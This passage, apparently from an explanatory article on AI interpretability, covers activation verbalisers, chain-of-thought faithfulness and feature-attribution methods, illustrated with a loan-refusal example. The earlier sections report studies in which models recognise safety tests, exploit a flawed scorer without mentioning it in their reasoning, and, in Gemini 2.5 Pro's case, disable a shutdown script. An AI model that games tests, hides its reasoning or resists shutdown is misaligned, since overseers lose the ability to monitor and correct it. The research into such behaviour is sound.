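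So far, the method has been most useful for suggesting explanations that people can check in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. One such message mentioned vodka, but this did not seem to be the cause, because the descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka" and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They began to suspect the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. This explained how the model had acquired the habit, which is often the hardest thing to find out about a neural network.

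The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Two teams give up on complete accounts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how a neural network works. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had changed its priorities, partly because progress had been disappointing. Methods that split activations into labelled components leave an error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which hides what the first part did. Models also increasingly write long chains of reasoning, choose words partly at random and use other software, so a full account would have to cover much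 more than one pass through the network.

The team thinks partial understanding can still be useful. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never misbehaved on Anthropic's existing safety tests because it was good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers changed the model's behaviour without needing to know how it recognised a test. They compared its activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the activations while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

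A critical post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that when researchers judge their methods against simpler ways of getting results, the work that survives is whatever gets the best results, whether or not it produces understanding. The objection has some force here, because the subtraction rescued a safety test but didn't bring anyone closer to a full reason for anything Sonnet 4.5 did.

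Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had earlier hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. The summary of an interview Wiblin recorded with him in July 2025 gives the more modest goal of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time. That would greatly help engineers who monitor thousands of conversations for signs of deception, but it would help a single loan applicant less, because a missed concept might be the one that decided her case. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that labelled components are good for coming up with explanations nobody expected, but that simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

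Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift in December 2026. It now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team also tries to explain individual incidents in which a model did something harmful or tried to cover up a forbidden action.

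Other researchers have recently become more optimistic about the complete account. Many had stopped studying individual neurons, the basic units of a network, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both the fronts of cars and the faces of cats. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread this evidence and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that one can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

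These results weaken one reason for thinking a full account is out of reach, but the account would still be long. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Shone and Dunlap examined, is small by current standards and has about 459,000 of these neurons. A fifteen-word description of each would come to nearly seven million words. Only some of the neurons matter for any one output, which could make a local explanation much shorter. But Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

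### Asking the model

Asking a model for its reasons takes much less work than looking inside it, and anyone can read the reply. But the reply is another output of the same model. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, the attribution graph showed two parallel routes to the answer, one for the rough size of the total and one for its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Many texts explain addition this way, and the model had presumably learned to give that explanation separately from learning to add.

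Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is a better candidate for the model's actual reason than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses the text as input when it produces the answer. But the model can also use information that it never writes down. To test for this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. The researchers count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint in these cases.

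Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, they trained a model in settings where it could score highly with wrong answers by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings its written reasoning mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of cases.

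A bank could run the same test on its own model. It might add a note to 1,000 old applications saying that the branch manager would rather not lend, and look at the ones that change from approval to refusal. At the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three out of four explanations for these refusals would leave out the note. They might cite a missed payment instead, even though the model had approved the same application before the note was added. Even if a model always mentioned the note, it could still be leaving out other influences that nobody had thought to test.

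The models in those experiments are now out of date, and evidence from 2026 suggests that newer ones can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding is about how often models mention hints, so neither can be compared directly with the figures from 2025.

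Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 shows signs of recognising a test. On 16 sets of tests, they compared what the model wrote with the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations. The model wrote about being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on only one set. The descriptions contained signs of this recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on ten sets, and on seven of those the model never wrote about it. The descriptions also contained such signs in 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests.

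The same researchers ran a small experiment that resembles the hint test. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always produced an even number and never mentioned the reward. But the effect depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

Written reasoning can still lead people to the right explanation if they check it. Nanda and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt to keep itself running. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt making clear that shutdown took priority, the model complied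 every time. This change in behaviour was much stronger evidence for the explanation than the written reasoning that suggested it.

### Changing the prompt

Researchers can automate this kind of experiment without the model's own account or access to its activations. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) presents a method for finding the parts of a prompt that lead a model to produce a certain kind of text, such as toxic text. It adapts a method for models that use tabular data, which finds a change to the input that would have changed the outcome.

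Language models make this harder because they can respond differently to the same prompt. If the bank's model refuses the applicant in eight runs out of ten, the bank can't simply say that she would have got the loan without a certain sentence in her letter. She might also have got it if the bank had run the same letter again. Goethals and colleagues therefore look at many outputs together:

1. Run the prompt several times and let a separate program, a classifier, rate each output. Combine the ratings into one score, such as the share of outputs that are toxic, and continue only if the score is above a chosen threshold.
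2. Replace one word at a time with underscores, and run each altered prompt the same number of times.
3. If hiding a single word brings the score below the threshold, count that word as an explanation.
4. Try combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest, and skip any that contain a combination already found to work.

The search stops after five explanations or one minute. For long prompts, it can hide whole sentences instead of words.

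One of their examples uses GPT-2, an old and fairly weak model, with the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Over 100 runs, the stories were negative on average, though some were positive. The procedure identified the word "horrible". Removing it made the average positive, but many of the stories were still negative. If the researchers had asked what would make very negative stories rare, they would have got a different explanation or none.

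They also had two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, turn news headlines into articles, and looked for words that made the articles lean politically to the right. The procedure found an average of 3.1 explanations per headline for LLaMA and 4.8 for OLMo, most of them single words. So removing any one of several words would often have been enough to change the result. Someone given only one of these explanations could easily think that word alone was responsible.

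These are key-factor explanations, and they don't show how the model used a word or what effect the word would have in another headline. Some may also be flukes, because the researchers ran each version of a headline only ten times and counted a word as an explanation if fewer than five of the articles leaned right when it was hidden. If a headline produces right-leaning articles 80% of the time, an irrelevant word has less than a 1% chance of being counted. At 60%, the chance rises to about one in six, so a headline with twelve irrelevant words would yield about two false explanations. With 100 runs and a threshold of 50, the chance for each word would fall below 2%.

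## What it means for a factor to contribute

When researchers hide a word in a prompt and check whether the output changes, they assume that a word contributed only if the result would have been different without it. By this standard, nothing contributed to the applicant's refusal, because neither a clean payment record, a steady income nor savings would have got her the loan on its own. The bank cannot reasonably tell her that nothing counted against her, so it needs another definition of a contribution.

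### Four tests

A feature can contribute to an outcome in at least four senses:

1. It changes the outcome alone. If the feature had a different value and everything else stayed the same, the outcome would be different. Lawyers call this the but-for test.
2. It belongs to a minimal changing set. A changing set is a group of features that could change the outcome by taking other values together while everything else stayed the same. It is minimal if this stops being true when one leaves out any member.
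3. It belongs to a minimal sufficient set. A sufficient set is a group of features whose actual values fix the outcome, whatever values the other features take. Again, it is minimal if every member is needed.
4. It has an average effect. For each combination of values the other features could have, one works out how much this feature changes the output, and then takes the average. Shapley values are a popular version that averages over the orders in which the features could be revealed.

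*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines both kinds of set in symbols. Let *f* be the model, *x* the applicant and *S* a set of features. *S* is a changing set if *f*(*z* on *S*, *x* elsewhere) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at least one possible applicant *z*, and a sufficient set if *f*(*x* on *S*, *z* elsewhere) = *f*(*x*) for every *z*.

The refused woman has two minimal changing sets. She would get the loan if she had a clean record and an income (case 2) or a clean record and savings (case 3), but not if she had an income and savings without a clean record (case 5). She also has two minimal sufficient sets, because the bank refuses everyone with a missed payment (cases 5 to 8) and everyone with neither an income nor savings (cases 4 and 8).

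For the average effect, a missed payment turns an approval into a refusal in three of the four combinations of income and savings. The lack of an income does so in only one of the four combinations of payment record and savings, when the applicant has a clean record and no savings. The lack of savings also does so in only one case, when the applicant has a clean record and no income.

| Feature | Changes the outcome alone | In a minimal changing set | In a minimal sufficient set | Average effect |
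|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | no | yes, in both | yes, by itself | 3/4 |
| No steady income | no | yes, with the missed payment | yes, with no savings | 1/4 |
| No savings | no | yes, with the missed payment | yes, with no income | 1/4 |

These averages come entirely from other people's cases. The only comparison for the missed payment that involves the applicant is between cases 8 and 4, and the bank refuses both. The comparisons that involve her for income and savings also show no difference in the bank's decision.

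### When one cause is enough and when it takes two

The but-for test fails here because the refusal is overdetermined, meaning more than one set of facts was enough to produce it. Philosophers and lawyers studied such cases long before people wanted to explain computer models.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the example of a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree. If the fire needed both, removing either one would have prevented it, so each passes the but-for test. If either was enough, neither passes. The lightning's effect, averaged equally over the cases with and without a match, is the same in both situations. It makes a difference only when there is a match if the fire needs both, and only when there is no match if either is enough.

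The computer scientists Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, which concerns the causes of a particular event rather than of events of that kind in general. Under their 2001 and 2005 versions, we can test whether a fact is a cause by imagining, within some restrictions, that other facts had been different. If the arsonist had dropped no match, the lightning would have made the difference, so it is a cause. By the same reasoning, each of the applicant's three features is a cause of her refusal. Her missed payment would have mattered if she had had an income, and her lack of income would have mattered if her record had been clean.

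Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because it lets us hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. If the match or the lightning alone was enough for the fire, the two together are a cause, and each is only "part of a cause". For the applicant, the causes are the two minimal changing sets, and each of her features is part of at least one. Halpern admits knowing of no convincing way to show that one definition is right, but sees the new one's different treatment of the two fires as a point in its favour.

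Whether a factor counts as a cause also depends on how much of the mechanism we include. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause and Billy's is not.

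Something similar happens with the bank's program, which can check for a missed payment first or for an income and savings first. In a causal model with a variable for each check, only the missed payment caused the refusal if that check came first. Otherwise, the lack of an income and the lack of savings each caused it, and the missed payment didn't. Halpern considers this kind of dependence an advantage, because people who put the mechanism into the model presumably care about it. But an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan has no reason to care which check came first.

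Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply the theory to models that classify images. They treat the pixels as causes of the output and assume, as others had done, that no pixel influences another. Under this assumption, an explanation that holds for all possible images is a minimal sufficient set. They criticise a stricter definition in Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. Suppose three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. Under the stricter definition, only the three votes together explain the win, but Chockler and Halpern count each vote as an explanation by itself. An image of a cat can also have several explanations, such as the ears and nose or the tail and hind paws. By the same reasoning, the missed payment alone explains why the applicant was refused.

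The legal scholar Richard Wright had proposed a similar test for courts, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) gives conditions under which a version of this test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition of the time.

### What a sufficient set guarantees

If the bank tells the applicant that her missed payment was enough for a refusal, she can conclude that nobody with a missed payment gets a loan, whatever their other features. This guarantee is the main attraction of sufficient sets. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a minimal sufficient set a "sufficient reason", and Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues call it an "abductive explanation". Both terms belong to formal explainability, a field that uses logic to prove that explanations are correct.

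Darwiche and Hirth join all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or" and call the result the complete reason. For the applicant, this is "a missed payment, *or* no income and no savings", which is exactly the bank's rule for refusing anyone. So if she knows the list is complete, and assumes that a better record, an income or savings never hurts, she can work out the whole rule. This works only because all three features count against her. Someone with a missed payment and savings but no income (case 7) has only one sufficient reason, the missed payment, and learns nothing about what the bank requires of people with clean records.

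Sufficient sets can also reveal discrimination. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants who have good grades and who also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is male and from a rich town. Each of his sufficient sets includes his sex or his home town, so his admission depended on features the college shouldn't use. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her grades and exam result were enough to admit her, so her admission is unbiased. But her grades and home town were also enough, which proves that the college would make a biased decision about some other applicant.

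To get the loan, the applicant has to break both of her sufficient sets by fixing the missed payment and one of the other two problems. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that, in general, the minimal changing sets are the minimal ways of picking at least one feature from every minimal sufficient set, and that the same holds with the two kinds of set swapped. A feature therefore belongs to some minimal set of one kind exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of the other, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. This means the two tests always identify the same contributing features but group them differently. A yes-or-no feature passes the but-for test only if it is in every minimal sufficient set. None of the applicant's features passes, because her two sets have no features in common.

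### How hard they are to find

For the bank's rule, anyone can find the sufficient sets by reading the table. According to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), programs can efficiently find all the minimal sets of both kinds from such a table. But the table doubles in length with each added yes-or-no feature, and with 40 features it has over a trillion rows.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe a standard method that doesn't need the table:

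1. Start with all the features in the set.
2. Take out one feature and check whether any values of the features now outside the set could change the outcome.
3. If they could, put the feature back. If not, leave it out for good.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

Suppose the program first tries to remove the applicant's missed payment. It can, because the bank refuses everyone who has neither an income nor savings. Removing either of the other features would then allow an approval, so the program keeps both, and the result is "no income and no savings". If the program starts with income and then tries savings, it removes both and ends with "missed payment". The explanation she receives therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of order. The program also can't save time by testing each feature separately and removing all those that pass. Any one of her three features can be removed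 by itself, but if all three are removed, nothing guarantees the refusal.

Step 2 takes the most computation. For a neural network, checking that no combination of values changes the outcome is an NP-complete problem, so the time that all known methods take can grow explosively with the size of the problem. The program also has to repeat this check for every feature. Finding the sufficient set with the *fewest* features is harder still. Bassan, Huang and Katz report that this is NP-hard even for decision trees, where finding a minimal set is quick.

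Computing sufficient sets is manageable for some models used on tables of data. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) reports results for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. On a 12-feature dataset about adults, the sets had 5.6 features on average and took about a fifth of a second to compute. Ordinary sufficient sets cover only exact values, so a set that includes an income of £21,340 guarantees nothing for someone who earns a pound less. The paper addresses this by extending the explanation to a range of values where possible.

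Sufficient sets for image networks are much longer. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computed them for small networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. The minimal sets averaged between 114 and 333 features, depending on the network, and took between 9 and 138 seconds to find. The digit images have only 784 pixels each. For ResNet-2B, a deeper network, exact methods are still intractable, so the sets are sufficient but may be longer than necessary. A list of 300 pixels is hard to use as an explanation, even if every pixel is needed.

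These sets also have a weaker guarantee than the applicant's. The proof covers only images in which the other pixels change slightly, by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. A lender could prove in the same way that a missed payment was enough for applicants whose incomes were within a few pounds of hers, but she still wouldn't know what would happen if she found a better job.

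Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, avoid the computationally heavy proofs by blanking out parts of an image and looking for pixels that produce the original label by themselves. The method works on any model. Finding these pixels, along with other kinds of explanation, took about six seconds per image on a standard network. In one example, a few pixels were enough for the label "ladybug" when the rest of the image was blank, but restoring a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "adolescent newt".

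Sets can also be shorter if they only have to make the outcome probable. Bassan, Huang and Katz define a set as sufficient at level δ if people who share the applicant's values on it get the same outcome as the applicant with probability at least δ. If all eight cases in the loan table are equally common, the bank refuses three quarters of people without an income, so the lack of an income is a sufficient set by itself at a level of 75%. At 60%, the empty set is sufficient, because the bank refuses five in eight of all people. Chockler and Halpern describe a similar problem with brain scans. Since tumours are rare, a single pixel can seem to explain the label "no tumour", so they suggest calculating the probabilities only from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour.

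Relaxing the definition doesn't necessarily make the sets easier to find. In case 2, the bank approves an applicant with a clean record, an income and no savings. It approves three quarters of people with clean records, but only half of those who also have no savings. Adding her lack of savings to a set that contains only her clean record therefore makes the set less sufficient. Because this can happen, finding even a minimal set at a given level is NP-hard for decision trees.

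### Moving the score without affecting the decision

In the bank's small rule, the score and the decision are the same thing. Most lenders' models output a finer score, which a feature can change without changing the decision. If an applicant scores 0.30 and would have scored 0.45 with savings, her lack of savings lowered her score by 0.15. But if the approval threshold is 0.6, the bank would have refused her even with savings.

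*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives an example in which the feature with the largest effect on the score never affects the decision. The three features, *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃, are each 0 or 1. The score is *A*₁ + *A*₂ + 10*A*₁*A*₃ + 10*A*₂*A*₃, and the decision is positive if the score is at least 1.

For someone with all three features, the score is 22. The average effect is 10 for *A*₃ and 6 for each of the others. But if either *A*₁ or *A*₂ is present, the score is at least 1 without *A*₃, and if both are absent, the score is 0 with or without *A*₃. A bank that explained its decisions by the largest effects on the score would list *A*₃ first.

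The bank could calculate the average effects on the decision instead, and *A*₃ would then correctly get 0. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that this doesn't fully solve the problem, using real loans from the Lending Club platform. They trained a model on some of the loans and simulated a lender that refused anyone with an estimated default risk above 23%. One refused applicant could have got the loan by either borrowing less or earning more. When they lowered the limit by 2.5 percentage points, she needed to do both. The loan amount and her income each had a weight of 0.5 under both limits, so the weights didn't reflect the change in what she needed to do.

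Effects on the score still matter if the bank uses the score for something else, such as setting the interest rate. These effects can be misleading if the only question is why the bank refused the loan.

Mothilal and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch is common. They tested the features that two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, ranked highest on three datasets about income and credit. Often, changing one of these features alone didn't change the outcome, and keeping it fixed didn't preserve the outcome when others changed. On two of the datasets, changing features outside the top three altered more outcomes than changing any one of the top three.

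### Affecting the model without affecting the world

All four tests concern what the model does with its inputs. If the bank deletes the missed payment from the applicant's record, the model may score her differently, but she is no more likely to repay the loan. The missed payment may be a good predictor because it is a sign of something else, such as an unstable job. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore warn that a cause of the system's decision need not be a cause of anything outside the system. The X-ray model that relied on the word "portable" is an extreme case, since the word on the image does not cause illness.

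Conversely, something can cause a refusal without being a feature of the model. Suppose the applicant lost her job last year, and as a result has no income, used up her savings and missed a payment. If she had kept the job, she would have been case 1, and the bank would have approved her. So it is true that the bank refused her because she lost her job, even though the model has no feature for it. None of the four tests would show this, because they change the inputs as if each were independent of the others.

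Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021) try to take such connections into account in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*. Their system, LEWIS, uses past data and a diagram of which attributes influence which others. For someone the bank refused, it estimates the probability that the bank would have approved her if one attribute had been different and this had affected her other attributes in the usual way. In their example, an applicant called Maeve would have had a 28% chance of approval if she had wanted the loan for furniture. They call this probability a sufficiency score, but it measures whether a change would be enough for an approval, not whether her existing features were enough for a refusal.

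The diagram has to come from people who know how jobs, savings and missed payments affect one another. The bank cannot learn this by testing its model, because the model only shows how the bank responds to an applicant's circumstances, not what caused them.

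## How feature attribution divides up an outcome

The applicant's missed payment has an average effect of 3/4, and her lack of income and lack of savings have average effects of 1/4 each. These add up to 5/4, but a refusal (0) and an approval (1) are only 1 apart, so the bank can't present the effects as shares of her refusal. Feature attribution methods give each feature a number for its contribution to one output, and most aim for numbers that add up to the output when combined with a starting value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls such methods additive. Their explanations work like a bill that starts from a standard price and lists the extras and discounts.

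### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It works on any model because it uses only the model's outputs:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a text.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
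3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a few features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

There are only eight possible loan applicants, so the bank can use all of them as copies. If it weights them equally, the coefficients are the average effects with a minus sign: −3/4, −1/4 and −1/4. If it instead divides a copy's weight by three for each feature that differs from the applicant's, the coefficients shrink to −7/16, −3/16 and −3/16. As σ gets smaller still, they approach zero, because no single change to her application would alter the outcome. The explanation she receives therefore depends on σ, a technical setting that has nothing to do with her loan. The linear model also gets her own case wrong, since with equal weights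 it predicts −1/4 for her and the real output is 0.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no linear model that fits well, and they suggest telling users how good the fit is. With more features, the copies are only a random sample, so a second run can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users of LIME not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

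A developer can still spot a bad model from rough coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who sees these words in the explanation knows that the classifier will fail elsewhere.

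### Following the slope

If a model's output varies smoothly, its gradient measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes slightly. Let *c*, *i* and *s* equal 1 for a clean record, an income and savings, and 0 otherwise. The formula *c*(*i* + *s* − *is*) then reproduces the bank's rule. The applicant has 0 for all three, and the gradient there is zero for every feature, so it attributes none of the outcome to any of them.

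Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this problem by measuring the slope all the way along a straight line. The line starts at a baseline, which is a reference case to compare with the applicant's. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the share of feature *j* as

(*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ⱼ dα,

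where *x* is the case and *x*′ the baseline. In words, it is the change in the feature multiplied by the average slope along the line.

Suppose the baseline is an applicant with everything in her favour (case 1). On the line from her to the applicant being explained, *c*, *i* and *s* all equal *t*, which falls from 1 to 0. The slope for the payment record is 2*t* − *t*², which averages 2/3. The slopes for income and savings are both *t*(1 − *t*), which averages 1/6. Each feature falls by 1, so the shares are −2/3, −1/6 and −1/6, which add up to the whole difference of −1.

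These shares depend on what the formula does at values such as "half a clean record", which no applicant can have. If the bank used *c*² instead of *c*, all eight outcomes would stay the same, but the shares would become −5/6, −1/12 and −1/12. The method makes more sense for features that vary smoothly, such as income or pixel brightness. It doesn't work on collections of decision trees, because their scores change in jumps.

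### Taking the features in every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. To apply it to a model, people treat the features as the members and the output as the earnings. They also need a value function, *v*(*S*), which gives the model's expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known. One common version keeps the applicant's values for the features in *S* and averages the output over the other features' values in the population.

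Assume that half of all applicants have a clean record, half have an income and half have savings, each independently of the others. The eight cases are then equally common, and the average output is 3/8. If we know only that she missed a payment, the expected output is 0. If we know only that she has no income, or only that she has no savings, it is 1/4. If we know any two of these three facts, it is 0.

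A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

| Order of revealing | Missed payment | No income | No savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| payment, income, savings | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| payment, savings, income | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| income, payment, savings | −1/4 | −1/8 | 0 |
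| income, savings, payment | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| savings, payment, income | −1/4 | 0 | −1/8 |
| savings, income, payment | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| **Average** | **−5/24** | **−2/24** | **−2/24** |

The averages add up to −9/24, or −3/8, which is the full drop from the average output to her refusal. The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same features come first. For *n* features in a set *N*, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

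φⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* ⊆ *N* that leaves out *j*. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *j* in a random order. For the missed payment, the formula gives 2/6 × (−3/8) + 1/6 × (−1/4) + 1/6 × (−1/4) + 2/6 × 0 = −5/24.

The missed payment has by far the largest share, but clearing it alone wouldn't get the applicant her loan. Its share of −5/24 is an average over situations in which some facts about her are unknown, so it doesn't measure what she would gain by clearing the payment.

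Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole difference.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always make the same difference get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if one adds two value functions together, the shares add up too.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines why only one way of dividing the outcome meets the dummy, efficiency, symmetry and linearity conditions. One can build any value function from simple ones that equal 1 when a particular group of features is complete and 0 otherwise. For each simple function, features outside the group get nothing under the dummy condition, and the group's members share the 1 equally under efficiency and symmetry. By linearity, these results add up to the attribution for the original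 function.

But the proof that Shapley values are unique applies only after someone has chosen the value function. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that people have chosen it in many ways, so the same model and applicant have many sets of Shapley values, each unique only for its value function.

### How software estimates the shares

Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. An exact calculation requires the value of every set of features. Three features form eight sets, but twenty form more than a million, and each value is an average over many people. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about twenty features, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut.

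Programs can sample some of the orders and some of the people instead. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) show how much uncertainty this can add. Their model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. When they compared that hour with 100 others chosen at random, the time of day seemed to lower the prediction by 10 rentals, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to +15. When they used all the test data, the interval was 0 to 5. At the time, the official SHAP software warned users who chose more than 100 comparison cases.

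Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, calculates the shares by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but with different weights. A set of *k* features out of *n* gets the weight

(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one or nine gets 70 times as much weight as a set of five. The fitted model must also match the baseline and the real output exactly, so it can't miss the applicant's own case as LIME's did. If the program uses every set, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

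Some models allow faster methods. For a collection of decision trees, TreeSHAP follows the branches to compute exact shares in time that doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. If each £1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score and the applicant earns £5,000 less than average, her income's share is −0.05.

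### Compared with whom?

So far, the Shapley calculation has compared the applicant with the whole population. She may be more interested in how she differs from people who got the loan. If the baseline is case 1, who has all three features in her favour, the bank can turn that person into the applicant one feature at a time and see which change loses the loan:

- If the payment record changes first or second, it loses the loan. This happens in four of the six orders.
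- If income changes first and savings second, savings lose it.
- If savings change first and income second, income loses it.

The shares are therefore −2/3, −1/6 and −1/6. They match the integrated gradients for the same baseline, but wouldn't have if the bank had used the formula with *c*².

The applicant's sister has a clean record and an income but no savings (case 2). When the two are compared, savings get a share of 0 because neither has any. Changing the sister's record or income to match the applicant's is enough to lose the loan. Each of these changes comes before the other in half the orders, so record and income each get a share of −1/2. Comparing the applicant with her brother, who has savings but no income (case 3), swaps the shares for income and savings.

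| Baseline | Missed payment | No income | No savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −5/24 | −2/24 | −2/24 | −3/8 |
| Case 1, all in her favour | −2/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1 |
| Case 2, her sister | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| Case 3, her brother | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Everyone approved | −5/9 | −2/9 | −2/9 | −1 |

All five rows describe the same refusal by the same rule, and all five are correct. The lack of savings explains half of the difference between the applicant and her brother but none of the difference between her and her sister. If a bank sends her a list of shares without naming the baseline, she can't tell which comparison the shares explain.

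Merrick and Taly prove that a group's shares are the average of its members' shares. The last row, for example, is the average of the three above it. In the first row, the five refused applicants contribute nothing to any share, which makes the numbers smaller.

They recommend choosing the comparison deliberately, and tested this on real loans from Lending Club. Their model gave a high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, and they assumed the lender accepted only 15% of applications. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts added 0.10 to the risk, while income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio added nothing. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants, recent accounts added 0.11, and the other three features added 0.02 to 0.03 each. A borrower who saw only the first comparison might think that a better credit score would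 not help.

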